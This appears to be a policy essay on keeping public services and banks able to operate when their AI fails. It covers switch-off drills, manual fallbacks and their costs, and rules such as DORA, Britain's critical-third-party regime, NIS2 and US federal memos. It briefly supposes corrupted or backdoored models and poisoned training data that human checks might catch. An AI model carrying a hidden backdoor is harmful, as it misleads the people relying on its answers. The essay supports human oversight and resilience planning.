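The office should also write down in advance when it will switch the AI off and who can order it. For example, if a daily test finds ten errors, staff could check every answer before a decision goes out. If the next day's test finds ten again, the office could return to the earlier version. If both versions fail, the office would switch the AI off and send urgent cases to people. A manager who has to invent such a rule during an incident will be under pressure to wait another day. The office also needs a working fallback, because without one, an attacker who can trigger the AI's shutdown can shut down the office too.

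### Turning the AI off on purpose

In a November 2026 column for *Arab News*, written after a series of outages in the United States, Dalia Al-Aqidi argued that before governments use AI in public services, they should test what happens when it fails. She asked whether a patient could still book an appointment, and whether someone whose application the software wrongly rejected could reach a person who could reverse the decision.

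Medicine and aviation offer examples of such tests. The Norwegian trial was in effect a long switch-off exercise, and it showed that doctors could do without the AI. Casner and colleagues ran a harsher test. Without telling the pilots, they disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three failures. Recognising them was among the pilots' hardest tasks. An announced exercise would not have revealed this, because people who know that the warnings are off watch the instruments more closely.

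These tests measured individuals, but a government office could fail in other ways. Caseworkers might all remember how to assess a claim, but only the AI's account might have permission to open the scanned letters. The office has to switch off the real system to discover such a problem.

It can do this with little disruption by starting small. Suppose one team that receives a tenth of the cases works without AI for a day. It gets 1,000 cases and handles 200, leaving 800. The whole office, with its spare capacity of 2,000 cases a day, can clear them in less than half a day. The exercise should record how long the team took to start working without AI, how many cases it finished, how many it got wrong and whether it found the urgent ones. Later exercises could involve more teams, come without warning or fall on a busy Monday.

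A one-day exercise reveals little about how a service would cope in the second week of an outage, when staff are tired and temporary arrangements start to break down. But within the first hour, it would expose most fallbacks that exist only on paper.

### Are idle fallbacks worth the money?

Fallbacks cost money every year, may never be used, and decay when idle. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, notes that designers have struggled for decades to maintain skills at a reasonable cost, and that some soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real in their careers.

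This objection has some force. If a caseworker can decide 20 claims a day by hand, the office needs 100 caseworkers to decide 2,000. At $70,000 each, they cost $7 million a year. If their only job were to cover one three-day outage a year, they would decide 6,000 claims during it at more than $1,100 each, which few taxpayers would accept, though they would also clear the backlog afterwards.

But the staff can spend most of their time on appeals, home visits and difficult claims, and decide ordinary claims by hand one day a month. This takes about 5% of their time, or $350,000 a year, much of which isn't wasted because they are deciding real claims. They would decide about 24,000 a year this way. If they do so before seeing the AI's answers, they also provide the independent check that catches a corrupted model. One day a month is a guess at how much practice is enough. The 1971 pilots had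 lost a good deal of skill after four months without practice, so once a year is probably too rare.

Doctors have proposed much the same thing. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of how staff perform with and without it. They say it can be acceptable for people to stop practising part of a job, since they may use the time for something more valuable, but it becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills it will need if the AI is absent or wrong.

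Aviation regulators also encourage pilots to practise flying by hand. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, the US guidance, FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), advises pilots to use automation where it reduces the workload but to stay proficient at flying without it. The European equivalent, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), makes recommendations that airlines don't have to follow.

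Practising without AI on real cases makes the service worse where the AI does better work than people. For example, if AI really helps doctors find more adenomas, a patient examined on a day without it is worse off. Staff can avoid this by practising on simulators or old cases, although they may try less hard when nothing is at stake.

A fallback can also be useful when there is no outage. An office that can manage without its AI for a week can switch it off when it merely suspects a problem, and can refuse a supplier's price increase. These benefits are hard to budget for, which may be why managers overlook them.

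Some uses of AI don't justify backup arrangements. If a tool that drafts memos fails, the office can wait or write its own. *The AI Resilience Gap* suggests ranking each use by how critical it is and how easily something else could replace it, then spending the money on the critical ones. For a few of those, such as spotting card fraud, people can't take over the work at any price, so a bank has to keep its old fraud rules up to date or decide in advance which payments to hold back.

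## What do laws and regulators require?

Financial regulators in the European Union and Britain require firms to plan for the loss of a technology supplier and to test those plans. This limits a bank's freedom to decide whether to keep a fallback for its fraud detector. Power and water operators have looser duties, and AI-specific rules seldom cover fallbacks. The table lists the requirements as of December 2026.

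| Rules | Do they cover AI model suppliers? | Do they require tested fallbacks? | Have regulators applied them to an AI supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU finance (DORA) | Through customers' contracts, or directly if regulators name the supplier as critical | Yes, from financial firms | Only to clouds that also sell AI |
| British finance (critical third parties) | Directly, if the Treasury names the supplier | Yes, from financial firms under separate rules | Only to clouds that also sell AI |
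| EU essential services (NIS2) | Not as a category, though clouds and data centres are covered | Continuity plans, but not specifically for AI | No known case |
| British data centres | No, only the buildings and their operators | Not for the loss of a model | No |
| Allied guidance on industrial control | It advises the operators who use AI | It recommends them but binds nobody | Does not apply |
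| US federal AI purchasing | Through contracts | No, though older security rules require contingency plans | Through contracts only |

### DORA and its list of critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, trading venues and most other financial firms. A firm's management body must approve its arrangements for technology risks and is responsible for them, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. *The AI Resilience Gap* points out that these duties also cover AI systems that support financial services, because they count as technology like any other.

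The duties in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) come closer than most to requiring a working fallback. A firm must test its continuity plans at least once a year and have a tested plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical or important function. But DORA lets the firm choose its fallback. A bank could probably comply by planning to switch from one AI model to another, which would have been little use when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at the same time one morning.

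Most AI suppliers encounter DORA only in their customers' contracts. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists the subjects these contracts must cover, including disaster recovery, the return of data, termination, audits and subcontractors. Suppliers that support critical or important functions must also take part in tests where specialists imitate real attackers.

Regulators can oversee a supplier directly once they have named it as critical to the financial sector. They published their first list on 18 November 2025 (Katten Muchin Rosenman, *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*). It names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). The overseers can demand information and inspect premises, but their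 recommendations do not bind the supplier. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using a supplier's service, but this threat is credible only if the banks can manage without the service. Risk managers have also questioned how much of the suppliers' American operations the list covers (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

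None of the 19 is purely an AI company. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria, but he gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. An official at Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm to join the list "sooner rather than later".

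Until then, whether a model comes under direct oversight may depend on where the bank buys it. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud is at least dealing with a company on the list, while a bank that buys it directly from Anthropic is not.

Google Cloud and Microsoft both had outages while on the list. Google Cloud's outage in October 2026 affected several European financial firms for hours, and Microsoft's in November lasted 24 hours. One year is too short to judge the oversight, and nobody can count the outages it may have prevented. But banks that use a supervised supplier clearly still need their own plans for outages.

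### Britain's critical third parties

Britain's regime is similar. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, designates suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England and two other regulators then oversee them jointly. According to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), the power covers any company that provides services to British finance. The government would therefore not need a new law to designate an AI developer.

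The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, none of which is mainly an AI developer. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the government expects the total to remain small. Oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so a designated cloud provider's AI models may fall outside it.

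Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They must also test whether they could keep those services running through a severe disruption. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency planning. Under separate rules, they must identify their important services, set a limit on the disruption they can tolerate to each, and show that they could stay within it in severe but plausible conditions.

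In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating the AI and cloud providers that finance depends on most. The committee has since welcomed the first four designations and said the government may need to add specific AI firms later, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives the committee some support. It found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, those that matter most, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. But an outside supplier could be a fraud-detection specialist as easily as a large developer like OpenAI. So the figure doesn't show how many important services would stop if one large developer failed, which the Treasury would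 most need to know.

### What "The AI Resilience Gap" thinks these rules miss

Jonathan Shelby, an Oxford computer scientist, argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that firms face two sets of rules that nobody has properly connected. One set, which includes the EU's AI Act, covers whether an AI system is accurate, fair and well documented. The other, which includes DORA, covers whether a service survives when something fails. A bank can have a model that meets every rule in the first set and still have no way to operate without it.

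He thinks the way firms are organised makes this worse, because specialists in AI risk check the model while a different team plans for outages, and the two seldom share a list of what the firm depends on. He therefore wants firms to record which services rely on each AI system. He also wants them to add up how much they rely on each supplier, since one that matters little to any single service might support five of them.

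Shelby also argues that the resilience rules measure the wrong thing for AI, because firms usually define a tolerable disruption by how long it lasts. Suppose an online lender scores 2,000 loan applications a day and tolerates four hours without service. A five-hour outage breaches the limit and delays about 400 applications. If the model instead starts to misjudge an extra 2% of applicants and nobody notices for 60 days, 2,400 more people get the wrong decision, but the lender has not breached its limit because the service never went down. Shelby proposes that firms also set a limit for wrong answers and decide in advance when a worsening model counts as having failed.

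This last point is the strongest part of the paper. The legal gap seems narrower than the title suggests, because Shelby says both DORA and the British rules already apply to AI. His three worked examples are invented, so they can't show how many banks have neglected it. He expected AI companies to be among Britain's designated suppliers, but so far only cloud providers have been designated.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include some that decide who receives public benefits, mention backup plans as one way to make a system robust but do not require them. The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later.

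The EU's three financial supervisors are more satisfied with the law. European Supervisory Authorities' *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026) calls DORA and the AI Act a "solid foundation" for managing cyber and AI risks. But that statement, like much of the recent guidance, is mainly about criminals who use AI to attack banks. Later the same month, European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) warned that attackers could use AI to exploit single points of failure shared by many firms. Following this advice would make a bank harder to hack, but the bank could still be helpless if its own AI model stopped working.

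Some measures against attackers could make outages more likely. Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested in December that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security fixes, Reuters reports. Attackers now find flaws faster, which is a good reason for haste, but a very short deadline would leave less time for the kind of staged release that CrowdStrike adopted after its failure.

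### Power, water and data centres

Outside finance, the main EU law is the NIS2 directive of 2022, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024 (many were late). It covers energy, transport, water, health care, central government, cloud services and data centres. Organisations must manage backups, plan for disaster recovery, check the security of their suppliers and report serious incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours.

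NIS2 does not list AI developers as a category. A developer that runs its models for customers might count as a cloud provider, depending on how national regulators read the definition. A water company that uses AI to control its pumps is covered either way and needs a continuity plan, but the directive does not specifically require the plan to work without AI.

Britain declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave operators closer contact with government and help in an emergency, but imposed no new legal duties by itself. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would impose security and reporting duties on data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, and these could in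 principle include an AI developer. The bill would not cover central government.

Rules for data centres may keep the power on and intruders out, but they do nothing about a corrupted or withdrawn model.

The most direct official advice on fallbacks concerns the computers that control pumps, valves and power lines. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its Australian counterpart issued guidance on AI in these systems, together with agencies from several allied countries. They advise operators to design each system so that its AI can fail without stopping or endangering the plant, to keep the skills needed to run the plant by hand, and not to let language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, so a utility that ignores it today breaks no rule, though regulators or courts may one day treat it as the standard that a careful operator should have met.

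### Must a government be able to work without its AI?

The US rules on federal AI come mainly from two memos that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memo on buying AI tells agencies to avoid depending on one vendor. Their contracts should make prices clear and let them take data and models elsewhere. Such terms make it easier to leave a vendor, but agencies still have to adapt to a new model.

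The memo on using AI sets minimum practices for "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's access to benefits. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, keep people in charge and give those affected a way to appeal. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it or obtain a waiver. The memo in effect assumes that an agency can switch off a failing system, but it does not require the agency to check that it can.

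Older security rules come closer to requiring a fallback. For most federal computer systems, agencies must have and test a contingency plan for keeping essential work going during a disruption. But the test can be just a discussion, which would miss problems that appear only when someone switches off the real system.

Neither memo covers national security systems, such as the classified networks where the Pentagon used Claude. The laws the Pentagon used against Anthropic let it exclude a supplier but did not require it to have a replacement ready. The AI rules therefore do not require federal agencies to prove that staff or older software could take over, though an agency can still require that proof from its own managers.

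### Proposals for the United States

In its August 2026 report, ARI wants the president to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector. One federal agency would then coordinate its protection, identify the most important companies, and work with them on security and resilience standards. AI companies would have to report serious cyber incidents under a 2022 law. ARI also wants CISA and the government's AI standards centre to publish security baselines for AI data centres, and Congress to pay for research into protecting them.

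The case for a new sector rests on four tests that CISA proposed in 2021: the sector's assets must share a function, disrupting them must cause severe damage, existing rules must be inadequate, and coordination must help. The government declined to make space a sector in 2024, partly because officials thought the industry already overlapped too much with other sectors. One could make the same objection to AI, which hospitals, banks and power companies use. ARI replies that agencies already regulated space, while no authority oversees the particular risks of AI, such as poisoned training data and stolen model weights.

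That reply is reasonable. The United States has no map of who depends on which model, and a lead agency could start one. But ARI's recommendations mostly protect suppliers, and none would specifically require a hospital or a ministry to keep a way of working without AI.

Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubts that new mandates would help. His *Scaling Intelligence* argues that cybersecurity rests on assumptions nobody has revisited, for example that sophisticated attacks are expensive and that a person will notice when something looks wrong. He proposes that every company write down the security assumptions behind its use of AI and review the list each year. The White House's cyber director would have six months to produce a similar inventory for civilian agencies and critical infrastructure.

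This would cost little and could reveal changes that happened without a decision. Nguyen gives the example of a company that discovers it automated its approval process two years ago without any manager formally agreeing to it. A benefits office could use the same register to record that "staff can decide urgent claims by hand". Somebody would then have to check whether that is still true, because a false assumption can be copied from one year's list to the next.

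### Who should carry the duties?

Many of these rules put the burden on users, who often cannot inspect the systems they buy. A small bank may have a contractual right to audit an AI developer but lack staff who could examine a model and have little power to negotiate better terms. Shelby concedes that his proposal to monitor models for declining quality is much harder to follow when users can only access the model through a supplier's interface.

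This is a good argument for overseeing suppliers directly. A regulator can require a developer to explain where its models run and which other companies it depends on, which a single customer might never find out. But users still have some duties. Only the benefits office knows which claims are urgent and who could handle them by hand, and it can test the manual process without inspecting the model.

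Compliance costs could also strengthen the largest suppliers. Rules that cost $5 million a year to meet would take 5% of revenue from a supplier with sales of $100 million, but 0.01% from one with sales of $50 billion. Smaller suppliers might stop selling to banks, leaving them with fewer alternatives. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September 2026 against letting large AI companies have "regulatory capture", meaning too much influence over their own regulation, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He was talking about liability and open models, but resilience rules could have the same effect.

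The objection applies more to DORA's contract terms, which smaller suppliers must also accept, than to designation, which falls mainly on companies that many firms already depend on. Designation might still help those companies if customers saw it as a mark of quality, which may be one reason AI developers are interested in it. The FCA stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation by the regulators.

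Bessent would rather make developers liable for the harm their systems cause. This would give them a reason to prevent failures but leave them to decide how. Compensation arrives long after an outage, though, so an ambulance service would still need a fallback.

A rule could require critical services to switch off their AI once a year and report how much work they completed without it. This would largely avoid both objections, because users would not have to inspect the supplier and a small supplier would have nothing to pay. The service would bear the cost, so a government would probably have to impose the rule. An annual shutdown would not reveal a backdoor, and it would not show that a hundred agencies depended on the same model unless somebody collected their reports.
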